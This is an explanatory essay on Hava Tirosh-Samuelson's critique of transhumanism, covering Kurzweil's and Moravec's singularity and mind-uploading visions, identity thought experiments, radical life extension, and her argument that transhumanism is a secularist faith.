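# Hava Tirosh-Samuelson's critique of the singularity, mind uploading and superintelligence

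## Who is Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, and which futures does she criticise?

Transhumanism is a movement that aims to use technology to take human beings past their biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word in 1957, and in 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which had about five thousand members a decade later. Beyond better health and sharper minds, many transhumanists hope for the posthuman, a being so far past those limits that it no longer counts as human. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought at Arizona State University, has been writing against that hope since 2007. The futures she objects to most come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both expect that people will copy their minds into computers and that intelligence will eventually leave biology behind and fill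 the universe.

Tirosh-Samuelson came to the subject from the history of philosophy. After completing a doctorate at the Hebrew University in 1978, she wrote books on the Renaissance rabbi David ben Judah Messer Leon and on happiness in premodern Judaism. In 2008 she edited a volume on Hans Jonas, the German-Jewish philosopher who had criticised modern technology and the dream of enhancing humans long before the word transhumanism was common. The theologian Ted Peters lists these works at the start of an interview with her on the website Patheos, *Religious Transhumanism 6. Jewish?* (2023). From 2006 to 2009 she led an Arizona State project on transhumanism under the Templeton Research Lectures, with a grant from the Metanexus Institute, which promotes exchange between science and religion. In the first year, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that engineers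 could not reshape the human mind at will because natural selection had built it from specialised mechanisms. In the second year, Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz shifted the focus to culture and politics.

### Her texts on transhumanism

Her early essays came out of that project. *Facing the Challenges of Transhumanism* (2007), on the Metanexus site, introduces the movement through its views of human nature, enhancement, happiness and immortality. In June 2008 she edited a special issue of the institute's online journal and wrote its introduction, *Engaging Transhumanism*. Every contribution was critical, according to Metanexus' own account in *Humans Plus or Minus*, and some transhumanists thought the critics had misrepresented them. They replied in February 2009 in a second issue, guest-edited by Natasha Vita-More. Metanexus later put both sides into one book. It opens with Tirosh-Samuelson's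 historical overview, which is also online as *H-: Engaging Transhumanism* and contains her fullest early case against uploading and life extension.

Other scholars of religion are most likely to know her essay *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), published in the journal *Zygon*. She calls transhumanism a "secularist faith", a hybrid that secularises religious hopes and gives technology the power to save. *Technologizing Transcendence* followed in 2017, *In Pursuit of Perfection* in 2018 and *The Paradoxes of Transhumanism* in 2021. *The Transhumanist Pied Pipers* (2022), a chapter in a book on religious transhumanism, is subtitled as a Jewish caution against false messianism. By then her vocabulary was sharper, and in the Patheos interview she accuses transhumanists of "techno-idolatry", meaning that they venerate human-made technology, and its makers, in place of God.

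Her most recent text is a short debate statement on AI from the summer of 2026, which Ted Peters published in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*. In it she calls for the regulation of AI and describes the whole transhumanist programme as the "planned obsolescence" of humanity, meaning the aim of replacing biological humans with posthuman successors. She had already used the phrase in the 2012 essay.

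### Kurzweil: the merger and the upload

All of this rests on the predicted Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that human life changes irreversibly. Superintelligence, a machine intelligence far beyond the human level, would follow. Writers define "Singularity" differently. For many futurists it is the moment when AI becomes capable of its own growth and replication, as Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) points out, whereas Kurzweil means a fusion of people with their machines. Tirosh-Samuelson takes her definition from the religion scholar Robert Geraci, who emphasises machines that begin to teach themselves.

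Kurzweil starts from the price of computing. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he says that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months, and estimates that it is now some 11,200 times what it was when *The Singularity Is Near* was published in 2005. The two figures are consistent, since eighteen years of doubling at that rate gives a factor of about 11,600.

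In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts reconstructs how Kurzweil's 2005 book uses the price of computing to date the singularity. Kurzweil estimates that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world will spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That is enough for a billion thousand-dollar units, so each year's spending would add at least 10²⁶ computations per second. He then extends the trend until the total seems large enough to overturn human society, which happens in about 2045. The price trend is based on data, but AI Impacts remarks that the threshold is a guess.

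Mind uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind on a computer. Kurzweil's version of it, which Tirosh-Samuelson quotes at length from the 2005 book, goes under the name of "brain-porting":

1. A scanner captures all of the brain's "salient details".
2. Engineers re-create the brain's state on different and much more powerful hardware.
3. The resulting "software-based" human lives on the Web and projects a body whenever he or she wants one. It may be a virtual body in a simulated world, a hologram, or a physical body made of swarming nanobots, robots too small to see.

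The old biological body eventually dies, and the "mind file" carries on. Tirosh-Samuelson calls this cyber-immortality, living on indefinitely as an uploaded mind. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil had already said that immortality would depend on frequent backups. The *H-* essay notes his concession that information lasts only as long as it stays relevant, useful and accessible.

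All of this depends on the pattern view of the self, the claim that a person is a pattern of information that could survive in another material. Tirosh-Samuelson's criticism of uploading begins with this claim, because she holds that a human being lives, thinks and relates to others as a particular living body, which is called embodiment.

Her quotations convey Kurzweil's 2005 scenario well enough, but not the more gradual route with which he opens his 2024 book. There he divides the history of the universe into six epochs of information processing. The first four are physics and chemistry, life, brains, and human technology, and we are now in the fourth. In the fifth, people merge with their machines. He expects that during the 2030s they will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, which handle abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The nonbiological part of each mind will by then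 have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 the expansion will reach millions of times. This merger doesn't require anyone to leave their body behind on a particular day. In the sixth epoch, intelligence spreads outwards and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter that computes as densely as possible.

In Kurzweil's account, the machines become part of us, and he says outright that people are not in competition with AI. In 2012 Tirosh-Samuelson listed him among the engineers who expect machines to supersede the humans who designed them. Whether that is a fair summary depends on how one classifies a mind that is almost entirely nonbiological. Kurzweil considers it a human being who has grown, while she considers it a successor who has taken the human's place.

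### Where his dates stand

Kurzweil has changed his main dates very little. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer has to converse in writing so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He repeated the date in 2005 and 2024, but he now thinks a machine will probably pass sooner, as he told Science Friday. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* he says that 2029 is beginning to look conservative for human-level AI. He also told Science Friday that he is "sticking with" his prediction of 2045 for the Singularity.

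Kurzweil's dates for escaping death, which matter most to Tirosh-Samuelson, have changed more. She reports that he expects brain-porting around the late 2030s. The review of his 2024 book in Picciano's blog post *New Book* gives the early 2040s for uploading a whole brain. Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* describes uploading more loosely, as a transfer of memories and personality that may one day be possible. According to Nautilus, the 2024 book also predicts "longevity escape velocity", the stage at which medicine adds at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes, by 2030. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reported the later date and added that scientists were intrigued but far from convinced.

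Kurzweil graded his own predictions in 2010 and gave himself 86 percent. Some independent estimates are much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

### Moravec: the Age of Mind

Moravec, who once directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, described his vision of the future in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Tirosh-Samuelson has summarised it more than once, and her summaries differ.

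In the 2007 essay, the story begins with firms that want better service at lower prices and so replace workers with intelligent machines, as they have long been doing. Once robots make all the food and goods, people's only remaining work is to amuse one another. Superintelligent creatures whom Moravec calls "Exes", short for ex-humans, eventually tire of Earth's limits and seek their fortunes elsewhere in the universe.

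The 2012 essay describes a future in which people first upload their minds to supercomputers, which look after humanity's material needs. The machines then "tire of caring for humanity" and spread through space to discover the secrets of the cosmos, converting the universe into an "extended thinking entity" as they go. The Age of Robots gives way to an Age of Mind, in which only computation remains, and a "Mind Fire" makes earthly life meaningless until cyberspace absorbs it.

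That second account relies heavily on Geraci. Tirosh-Samuelson quotes the connecting story, including the machines' boredom with their human charges, from his 2008 article. She takes only a few short phrases from Moravec himself, and they come from two books published eleven years apart: the thinking universe from *Mind Children*, and the Age of Mind and the Mind Fire from *Robot*. The end point is therefore Moravec's, but the continuous sequence leading to it owes much to Geraci. The motives in the two accounts also differ, and creatures who outgrow a planet are a less chilling prospect than caretakers who lose interest in the people they look after.

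Tirosh-Samuelson makes a plainer mistake in *H-: Engaging Transhumanism*. She attributes to Moravec a 1999 prediction that "before the next century is over" humans will no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet. The sentence is Kurzweil's, from the prologue to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The mistake does little harm to her exposition, since Moravec held much the same opinion, but it shows how readily she conflates the two men.

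### Two distinctions

She describes the wider debate more carefully. In the *Zygon* essay, she argues that two groups use the word "posthumanism" but have hardly any contact with each other.

She calls one group, made up of philosophers and literary critics, cultural posthumanists. They want to stop treating "Man" as the centre of the world. Cary Wolfe, for example, describes the human being as a creature that has always evolved together with tools and other nonhuman things. Donna Haraway's *Cyborg Manifesto* (1985) took the cyborg, half organism and half machine, as an image of liberation from old boundaries, above all those of gender and nature. The technological posthumanists are engineers and computer scientists who intend to build the posthuman. They include Kurzweil, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Their work grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication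 in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s.

Tirosh-Samuelson thinks the two camps have much in common. Neither believes in a fixed human nature, and both welcome the blurring of the line between people and machines. She even says that both envision the eventual obsolescence of the species. But they disagree about the Enlightenment's faith in reason and progress, which the engineers see themselves as carrying on and the critics regard as bad metaphysics with harmful social results. She adds that cultural posthumanism tends to be secular, while the engineers' writings are full of religious motifs. Much of her later argument builds on this difference.

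The literary scholar Katherine Hayles described the posthuman outlook without endorsing it, which is why the sorting takes some care. Tirosh-Samuelson uses Hayles' *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) to summarise this outlook, which repeats the pattern view that information patterns matter more than any material body and treats biology as an accident of history. In the 2008 introduction, Tirosh-Samuelson also reports that Hayles disagrees with transhumanist rhetoric.

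She also distinguishes two strands within transhumanism, human enhancement in the present and cyber-immortality in the future. Enhancement includes gene therapy, embryo selection, memory drugs and neural interfaces. She considers this strand "straightforwardly secular", a continuation of nineteenth-century naturalism and utilitarianism. The cyber-immortality strand has an eschatology, a teaching about the final destiny of humanity and the world, and she calls its mentality apocalyptic. She acknowledges in the *H-* essay that others had made similar distinctions before her. Tooby separated an Enlightenment strand from a Romantic one, and the theologian Philip Hefner distinguished everyday "lower-case transhumanism" from the fantastic "upper-case" kind.

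Radical life extension, which means repairing the biological body to postpone death indefinitely, is hard to place in the 2012 scheme. Its best-known advocate, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, compares the body to a vintage car that keeps running as long as it is regularly maintained. Life extension keeps the body that uploading discards, and in the scheme it belongs with enhancement, on the secular side of the line. But it aims to hold off death without limit, and Tirosh-Samuelson objects to it on many of the same grounds.

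## Why does she reject uploading and the escape from death?

Tirosh-Samuelson has two objections to technological immortality, and she usually makes them together. The first is that an upload would not be the person whose brain it came from, so uploading fails as a way to survive. The second is that an endless life would not be worth having, even if someone could get it. The objections are independent, because someone can regard an upload as a mere copy and still want to live for a thousand years in a healthy body. Both appear in *The Immorality of Immortality*, on the site Religion Dispatches. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) dates this essay to 2 July 2008 and misprints the title as "Immortality of Immortality".

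### Why an upload would not be the person

She puts the argument most compactly in the Patheos interview. It comes to this:

1. Being me requires a body.
2. An upload in cyberspace has no body.
3. So the upload is not me, only a digital representation of me.

She allows that the representation may outlast her and mean something to people who care about her legacy. She was harsher in a 2016 lecture at Chautauqua, New York, where she said that transhumanists "basically want us to commit suicide in a sense", according to The Chautauquan Daily's *Tirosh-Samuelson Isn’t Down with Transhumanism* (2016). Pablo García-Barranquero's *Transhumanist Immortality* (2021) reports that the philosopher Nicholas Agar has also called uploading a possible form of suicide. But Agar's worry is that the computer might not be conscious, whereas Tirosh-Samuelson's objection would hold even if it were.

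A good deal depends on whether the first premise is about *a* body or *this* body. In the interview she says "a body", and a transhumanist can supply one, since Kurzweil's uploads project bodies whenever they want them. In the 2008 essay she speaks of "this body that is unlike any other". No replacement will do on that reading, but the premise is then exactly what defenders of the pattern view deny. Moravec, quoted by the theologian Victoria Lorrimar in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition* (2019), identifies himself with "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body" and calls the rest "mere jelly". Choosing between her view and his requires an independent test, which philosophers usually look for in imaginary cases.

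### One brain, two copies

Suppose a clinic scans Anna's brain on Monday and destroys it in the process. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes how this might work in *Mind Uploading*. Technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. On Tuesday the clinic starts Anna's file on two computers. Both uploads remember her childhood and believe they are Anna. One spends the week learning Portuguese, while the other quarrels with Anna's brother.

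Having Anna's pattern can't be enough to make someone Anna. If it were, as a simple pattern view holds, each upload would be Anna, and the Portuguese speaker and the quarreller would be the same person. They plainly aren't, because by Friday one knows things the other doesn't, and the clinic could switch one off while the other carried on. The problem remains even when the clinic runs only one copy, because it would be strange if Anna's survival depended on whether somebody started a second computer.

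Chalmers, who is sympathetic to uploading, considers a similar case in which the original brain survives the scan. BioDave, the biological original, naturally keeps Dave's friends and possessions, and DigiDave, the upload, looks like a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, why should destroying BioDave turn DigiDave into Dave? One answer is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Survival then depends on who else exists, and in Anna's case the two uploads are equally close to her. Chalmers prefers an answer based on Derek Parfit's work, in which strict identity is not what matters. Anna would survive as both uploads without being identical to either, although it would still be unclear which one owned her house.

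The two copies support Tirosh-Samuelson's conclusion better than her own premise does, because they count against the simple pattern view without relying on any claim about bodies. Even Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist philosopher, thinks that uploading will not preserve personal identity. According to The New Atlantis, he argues that the hope for uploading relies on a dualist view of the mind, which contradicts the materialism that transhumanists profess. In her 2007 Metanexus essay, Tirosh-Samuelson reports a similar criticism from Christian theologians, who regard the free-floating information pattern as the disembodied soul under another name.

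### One neuron at a time

Now suppose that tiny machines enter Anna's brain while she goes about her life. Each attaches to one neuron, learns to imitate it exactly, and then takes its place. The rest of the brain carries on as before, so Anna notices nothing. After some years she has no biological neurons left.

Chalmers sets out the argument with steps of one per cent a month. Let Daveₙ be Dave after n months:

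1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that is so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀, whose brain is wholly artificial, is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say either that one step ends Dave's life or that survival comes in degrees and he gradually fades away. The first view is harder to believe when the steps are smaller. If replacing a single neuron could kill him, the everyday death of neurons might be killing all of us. Chalmers replies to the second view that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be making us fade away too.

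This assumes that Dave stays conscious, which Chalmers argues for separately. If consciousness vanished when a single neuron was replaced, a tiny change would have a huge effect. If it faded gradually, Dave might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that his colours were as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, regardless of what it is made of. Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological disagree. The argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does.

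Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He then imagines the process taking hours, minutes and finally seconds, and finds it hard to see why an instant upload should be different in principle. Even so, he would hesitate before undergoing one that destroyed his brain. Other philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 34 per cent leaned towards a psychological theory of identity and 17 per cent towards a biological one, which is closer to Tirosh-Samuelson's. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death.

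Gradual replacement is a much harder case for Tirosh-Samuelson. Anna still has her own face, hands and scars afterwards, so the premise that she needs this body doesn't settle whether she has survived. Tirosh-Samuelson would have to add that the brain must remain biological, and she gives no separate argument for that. Kurzweil's 2005 book already described a gradual route, in a passage that Lorrimar quotes, where people upload themselves "gradually, never quite noticing the transfer".

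### Uniqueness and projected bodies

Tirosh-Samuelson also finds the pattern view reductive. In the 2008 essay she says that people who reduce humans to code commit "a dual sin" by erasing the features that make each person unique and forgetting how much of a person's otherness comes from having a particular body. In 2007 she credited the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas with the deepest version of this thought, that each of us is an Other whom nobody can reduce to sameness.

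Tirosh-Samuelson complains that Kurzweil treats humans "in terms of general patterns", which loses their uniqueness. A detailed enough scan avoids part of this objection, because a scan of Anna's brain would record connections that nobody else has. A pattern can be unique, as a fingerprint is. The brain scan would still leave out the rest of Anna, including her gait and the set of her face, unless the clinic scanned those as well. Her file could also exist in two copies, even if it differed from everyone else's. The charge of lost uniqueness is sound in that sense, but it is then the same objection as the copying problem.

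Kurzweil would also dispute the word "disembodied". He thinks that an uploaded mind "will need a body", since so much of our thinking is about physical needs and desires, and Bostrom suggests simulated bodies with ordinary sensations. Lorrimar cites both. Tirosh-Samuelson herself quotes descriptions of the projected bodies, so she can hardly mean that uploads would have none. Her remark at Chautauqua that a virtual world would be free of sex and desire has little force against this scenario. She has a better complaint, which is that an upload could change bodies at will and lose one without dying, so its life would never depend on a particular body. Her original charge applies better to Moravec, because he regards even a simulated body as temporary.

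Research on embodied cognition, which studies how thinking depends on the body beyond the brain, supports Tirosh-Samuelson more strongly. Lorrimar starts with metaphors that come from bodily experience. We speak of a warm welcome because affection often comes with physical warmth, and we think of "more" as "up" because the level rises when we fill a glass. She also cites brain imaging, which shows thinking spread over many structures rather than neatly divided into modules. She concludes that whatever kind of mind a computer might have, it could not really be a human mind, "because human minds come in human bodies".

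That conclusion is about kinds of mind, and Anna might conceivably survive as a mind of another kind. Lorrimar herself expects an upload to keep some of its old ways of thinking, as people who go deaf late in life keep their speech patterns. She also says that new ways of inhabiting the world might enrich thought, and she doesn't think theology rules out uploading.

Tirosh-Samuelson calls uploading unfeasible as well as incoherent. In 2007 she remarked that nobody yet knew what it means to have a thought. In a text first published in 2010, Chalmers saw no near-term technology that could record synaptic activity from outside a living brain, though he noted that imaging was improving fast. These are dated judgements about engineering, and her main argument doesn't depend on them, because a better scanner won't help if an upload cannot be Anna.

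### Why she thinks a life should end

On the value of a longer life, Tirosh-Samuelson mainly criticises Aubrey de Grey, who calls ageing a "humanitarian crisis". His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, would repair the body in many places. Gene therapy would copy the DNA of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, into the cell nucleus. Immune therapies would destroy worn-out cells, and enzymes from soil bacteria might also be useful inside human cells.

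She welcomes whatever this research can do against Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, but she rejects de Grey's comparison of the body to a vintage car. She says that people are organisms, and that organisms age and die because they are alive. This is a weak argument against de Grey, because it describes how life has worked so far, which is what he proposes to change.

Her argument is stronger when she explains what death does for the living. Following Hans Jonas, she sees mortality as a blessing as well as a burden. Living things must constantly work to stay in existence, and Jonas thinks things can matter only to beings in that position. She adds that people who know they will die make different decisions and live "less wantonly and superficially", and that old age brings a compassion that is hard to attain for anyone who thinks a good life means having fun. Jonas also argues that mortality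 is the counterpart of birth, which brings new people, and with them novelty and creativity, into the world.

De Grey's programme would not abolish death, however. García-Barranquero, following Agar, distinguishes immortality, with no chance of dying, from negligible senescence, in which the yearly risk of death stops rising with age but never reaches zero. If that risk stayed at one in a thousand, people would live for another thousand years on average, but only about 37 in a hundred would live that long, and fewer than one in a hundred would last five thousand years. They would still make their choices under the threat of death. Tirosh-Samuelson could reply that a fainter threat would focus their minds less, but then the dispute is about how much mortality we need.

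The same figures strengthen Jonas's point about birth. In a population of constant size with an average lifespan of 75 years, there is one birth a year for every 75 people. With an average lifespan of a thousand years, there would be one for every thousand people, or about a thirteenth as many.

Tirosh-Samuelson also defends human weakness. She argues that error and awkwardness show we are free, because they make us unpredictable, and that they let us feel compassion for people as imperfect as we are. The chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue, but he makes ethical and emotional choices that matter to other people. This argument is stronger against flawless successors than against long lives, because a 500-year-old would still make mistakes, and so would a faithful upload until somebody corrected its flaws.

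She expects lives of 150 or 500 years to bring more consumption, more war and more boredom, on a planet that can barely sustain the people already living on it. She calls the objection that life is a blessing and needs no further purpose "well taken", but replies that so many people already live without a sense of purpose that she doesn't want to prolong their emptiness. That seems a reason to give them something to live for, however long they live. The burden on the planet depends on how many children people have and how much they consume.

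Boredom is an awkward objection for a religious critic to raise, because philosophers also raise it against belief in an afterlife. Zaleski (2023), in *How to believe in immortality*, treats it as one of the critiques that believers have to answer. Tirosh-Samuelson's 2007 essay contains a possible answer. It cites the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who observes that transhumanists see eternity as only a very long time, not as a fundamentally different kind of existence.

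### The body as God's property

A secular reader could accept Jonas's arguments and the worries about boredom and the Earth, but Tirosh-Samuelson also argues from Jewish premises. In the 2008 essay she names three principles behind Jewish attitudes to biotechnology: God created humans in the divine image, the body belongs to God, and humans are God's partners in improving the world. These principles have mostly made Jews friendly to medicine. The physician acts as God's partner, and people have a duty to use therapies that preserve the body God has lent them. But God, as the body's owner, can set conditions, and God created humans as finite beings. She therefore calls the indefinite postponement of death "the highest form of human hubris".

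The line between healing and hubris is hard to draw. If there is a duty to treat heart disease at 80, there is presumably one at 120, and de Grey could present his whole programme as fulfilling that duty each time it arises. Tirosh-Samuelson does not say when the duty ends. She reports that Jonas thought it impossible in practice to separate therapy from enhancement in genetic engineering.

Her other Jewish premise is the resurrection of the dead, which she connects with the messianic age. In the Patheos interview, she says resurrection shows that the relationship between God and humanity presupposes embodied people. This is a good reason for a Jew to distrust a bodiless eternity, but it is hard to reconcile with her praise of mortality. In Isaiah 25:8 the prophet promises that God will destroy death forever, and Segal (2022) observes in *‘Those Who Taste It Merit Life’* that many people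 who believe in an afterlife expect it to be everlasting. So her disagreement with transhumanists must be partly about who ends death and how.

Resurrection also complicates her argument about identity. If God can bring Anna back after her body has turned to dust, being Anna can't require that her body survive without interruption. A believer may answer that God restores the very same body, but that answer gives a secular reader no reason to rule out the upload.

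Arvin Gouw, a medical researcher who also writes on theology, replied to her article *In Pursuit of Perfection* with *Optimistic Yet Disembodied* (Gouw 2018), published in the same issue of *Theology and Science*. In 2026 he answered her debate statement on Ted Peters' Substack, objecting that she treats human nature as "quite static" and makes preserving present biological humanity a moral goal in itself. He suggests that a Christian who expects divine grace to transform human beings can imagine technology contributing to the change. Lorrimar similarly argues that the imperishable resurrection body in 1 Corinthians would be as radical a departure from present life as a virtual existence.

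Within Judaism, the hardest case for Tirosh-Samuelson is Maimonides, the philosopher who died in 1204. He followed Aristotle in seeing God as a mind that eternally thinks itself, and he believed that the most developed human minds could gain such perfect knowledge that they would enjoy thinking forever without a body. She asks whether this makes him the first transhumanist and answers "Not really". In Maimonides's account, even Moses, the greatest of the prophets, remained human and turned what he understood into laws for others to live by. Maimonides kept the boundary between human and divine that, in her view, transhumanists want to erase.

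This answers the charge that Maimonides made humans into gods, but not the charge that he left the body behind. On that question he is closer to Kurzweil than Tirosh-Samuelson is, although Kurzweil wants to save a whole personality and Maimonides only the perfected intellect. She sides with Maimonides's thirteenth-century critics, who held that Jewish life is also about what people do and how they treat one another, which requires bodies. In the Patheos interview she says that she is offering her own understanding of the tradition and that other Jews may be more open to transhumanism. The Dayton Jewish Observer's *A work in progress* (2026) also treats mortality as central to a meaningful life in Judaism.

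### The reply that death is simply bad

Kurzweil's term for arguments like hers is "deathist rationalization", which means passing off the tragedy of death as a good thing. The Christian site Desiring God, in *Can Technology Delete Death?*, quotes him as saying that this is largely the role of traditional religion. The objection behind the term doesn't depend on technology. Death takes away everything a person would have gone on to enjoy, which for García-Barranquero includes sunsets and another reading of *The Divine Comedy*. Perhaps people who find wisdom in mortality are only making the best of what they cannot avoid.

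García-Barranquero also reconstructs an argument of Bostrom's that goes further. People normally value being alive, so they normally don't want to die. They therefore implicitly wish for their lives to go on indefinitely, which means they normally want to live, potentially, forever. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller calls this the "immortalist fallacy", because someone can want not to die without wanting to live forever. In a comment that García-Barranquero acknowledges, de Grey says the question of whether people want to live forever is confused. He argues that whether people want to go on living depends on how good their lives are at the time, so it makes no sense to decide now about living to 1,000, or even to 100. If he is right, Tirosh-Samuelson cannot know that 500-year-olds would be bored.

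García-Barranquero takes a position between the two camps. He rejects uploading, partly because he suspects that an upload might be unable to end a life it had come to hate. But he would welcome a cure for ageing in a biological body that can still die, so that people could decide for themselves when to stop. That choice would largely answer her fear of boredom, but not her points about birth and the crowded Earth, because those concern harm to other people, including those who would never be born.

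## Why does she call the singularity a faith and a dangerous utopia?

In her 2012 *Zygon* essay, Tirosh-Samuelson argues that the belief of people who look forward to mind uploading is a secularist faith, leaving aside whether uploading could work. She knows that many transhumanists are atheists and that Bostrom calls the movement an "extension of secular humanism", but she claims that transhumanists have taken over old religious hopes, above all immortality, and now expect technology to fulfil them.

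### What transhumanism shares with religions

She acknowledges that whether the label fits depends on what counts as a religion. Scholars usually mention belief in supernatural beings, ritual, prayer, a moral code, and a worldview with a community that lives by it. Transhumanism has no prayer, and she only predicts that it will develop rituals. But she does find a pursuit of perfection, a wish to rid society of poverty and sickness, a conviction that the future will be better than the past, and a preoccupation with transcendence, or getting beyond the ordinary human condition. She also finds an eschatology, although transhumanists expect to bring about the end by their own efforts. She cites Patrick Hopkins, who says the main difference between transhumanism and religion is in the "methods of transcendence". Religious believers pray, meditate and discipline themselves, while transhumanists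 turn to technology.

Several of these similarities are weak evidence. Socialists and public health campaigners also want to end poverty and sickness and expect a better future. The promise of immortality after a sudden break in history is more distinctive, but it belongs to the cyber-immortality strand. She regards the enhancement strand as secular, so the essay's title is broader than its argument supports.

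She also compares transhumanism with new religious movements, the loosely organised groups that offer an alternative to established religions. Amarnath Amarasingam argued in 2008 that futurology is one of them, with charismatic leaders, writings that followers treat as authoritative, an air of mystery and a nearly complete account of how people will be saved. Tirosh-Samuelson's example of such a leader is Kurzweil, who in her view cultivates a personal cult as other gurus do. She gives no evidence for this from how his readers behave.

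### Huxley, Geraci and Zimmerman

Her historical argument starts with Julian Huxley. In 1927, thirty years before he coined "transhumanism", he published *Religion without Revelation*. Under the name "evolutionary humanism" he urged people to take charge of their own evolution. He rejected the supernatural but spoke freely of destiny and the sacred. He supported eugenics all his life and became president of the Eugenics Society in 1959. His friends J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, both members of the British Communist Party, had similar hopes for science. Bernal imagined a mechanical man who would be a "break in organic evolution".

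Bernal's mechanical man is a plausible ancestor of Moravec's robots, but Huxley is a more doubtful one. He defined transhumanism as "Man remaining man, but transcending himself", a phrase Tirosh-Samuelson quotes in her Metanexus essay. The philosopher Max More, who gave the movement its first systematic doctrine, denies that even the word, in its modern sense, comes from Huxley. In *H+: True Transhumanism*, published by Metanexus in 2009, he says he coined that sense independently about two decades earlier.

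Her account of the singularity itself relies on Robert Geraci, who calls the expectations of Kurzweil and Moravec "apocalyptic AI". Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the world as it was and awaited a radical break that would begin a new age. Geraci reads Kurzweil as alienated from the limits of the body and awaiting a break after which minds will live in cyberspace. In this vision, evolution takes the place of God, and people make themselves immortal in their machines. Geraci also studied robotics in Japan, where Shinto priests consecrated some of the early robots. He found that Japanese engineers were happy to give robots human form, whereas American engineers tended to avoid it. He connects this with a spirituality in which separating mind from body makes little sense. His comparison is better evidence for her thesis than the list of shared features, because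 it suggests that the dream of a bodiless mind comes partly from Western religion and not just from engineering.

Michael Zimmerman traces Kurzweil's vision to Hegel, who had studied at a Lutheran seminary. Hegel described history as the process in which *Geist* (spirit or mind) becomes free and conscious of itself by working through humankind. This turned the Christian doctrine of the Incarnation into a philosophy of history, in which Jesus was as much a man who became God as God who became man. In Kurzweil's version, evolution takes the place of *Geist*. It produces humans, who produce posthuman minds, which "spiritualize" all the matter and energy in the universe and acquire the powers that believers attribute to God.

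The likeness to Hegel is striking, and Kurzweil's sixth epoch, in which intelligence spreads through the cosmos, fits it well. But this doesn't show that Kurzweil got the idea from Hegel, and Tirosh-Samuelson says that the development of his faith "requires a separate study". She draws a similar parallel with Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted humanity to raise the dead by scientific means. She concedes that Kurzweil may not have known the details, but he did tell *Rolling Stone* how technology might be used to resurrect his father. That remark is stronger evidence that he has secularised a religious hope than any genealogy of his ideas.

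### The postsecular setting and the paradoxes

The transhumanist movement numbered about five thousand people, but its ideas had spread remarkably far by 2012. Tirosh-Samuelson attributes this to what Jürgen Habermas and other social theorists call the postsecular moment. Religion has returned to public debate in secular countries, though many scholars had expected it to fade as societies modernised, and militant atheism has revived in the religious United States. A promise of eternal life in the language of computing suits such a time because it appeals to religious longings without asking anyone to give up science. Her explanation is plausible, but she has no evidence about who adopts transhumanist ideas or why. She also mentions more mundane causes, including the internet and support from officials at the US National Science Foundation.

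The essay ends with several paradoxes, the most serious of which is about freedom. Transhumanists call on people to take control of evolution and free themselves from biology, but in the future they imagine, technology determines what happens. The political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar complaint about Gregory Stock, an advocate of genetic enhancement. Stock urges people to take responsibility for their new powers and adds that they have "little choice". Winner concludes that Stock is only asking them to accept the inevitable.

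People can still freely choose to do what someone has predicted they will do. A demographer can forecast next year's weddings without forcing anyone to marry. But the paradox does apply to anyone who uses the forecast to end the argument by saying that we will merge with machines whatever we decide. It is even more troubling in genetics, where Tirosh-Samuelson draws on Habermas, who fears that genetic design will give the "made" power over the "grown". Parents who choose a child's genes use their own freedom to program the child, who had no say in it.

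Her second paradox is that transhumanists side with reason against religion but then "re-enchant" the world by giving machines the power to bring salvation. This is ironic but not contradictory, since someone can disbelieve in God and still expect a great deal from computers. She also says that exponential progress contradicts the "intuitive linear" view of history. Kurzweil makes the same point, and it is hard to see why it is paradoxical.

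### Does resembling a religion make a forecast false?

The singularity's resemblance to religious hopes doesn't by itself make predictions about it false. The computing power that a thousand dollars will buy in the early 2030s depends on chips and factories, so Kurzweil's estimate would be just as accurate if he had taken it from scripture. The eradication of smallpox also fulfilled a very old hope of healing.

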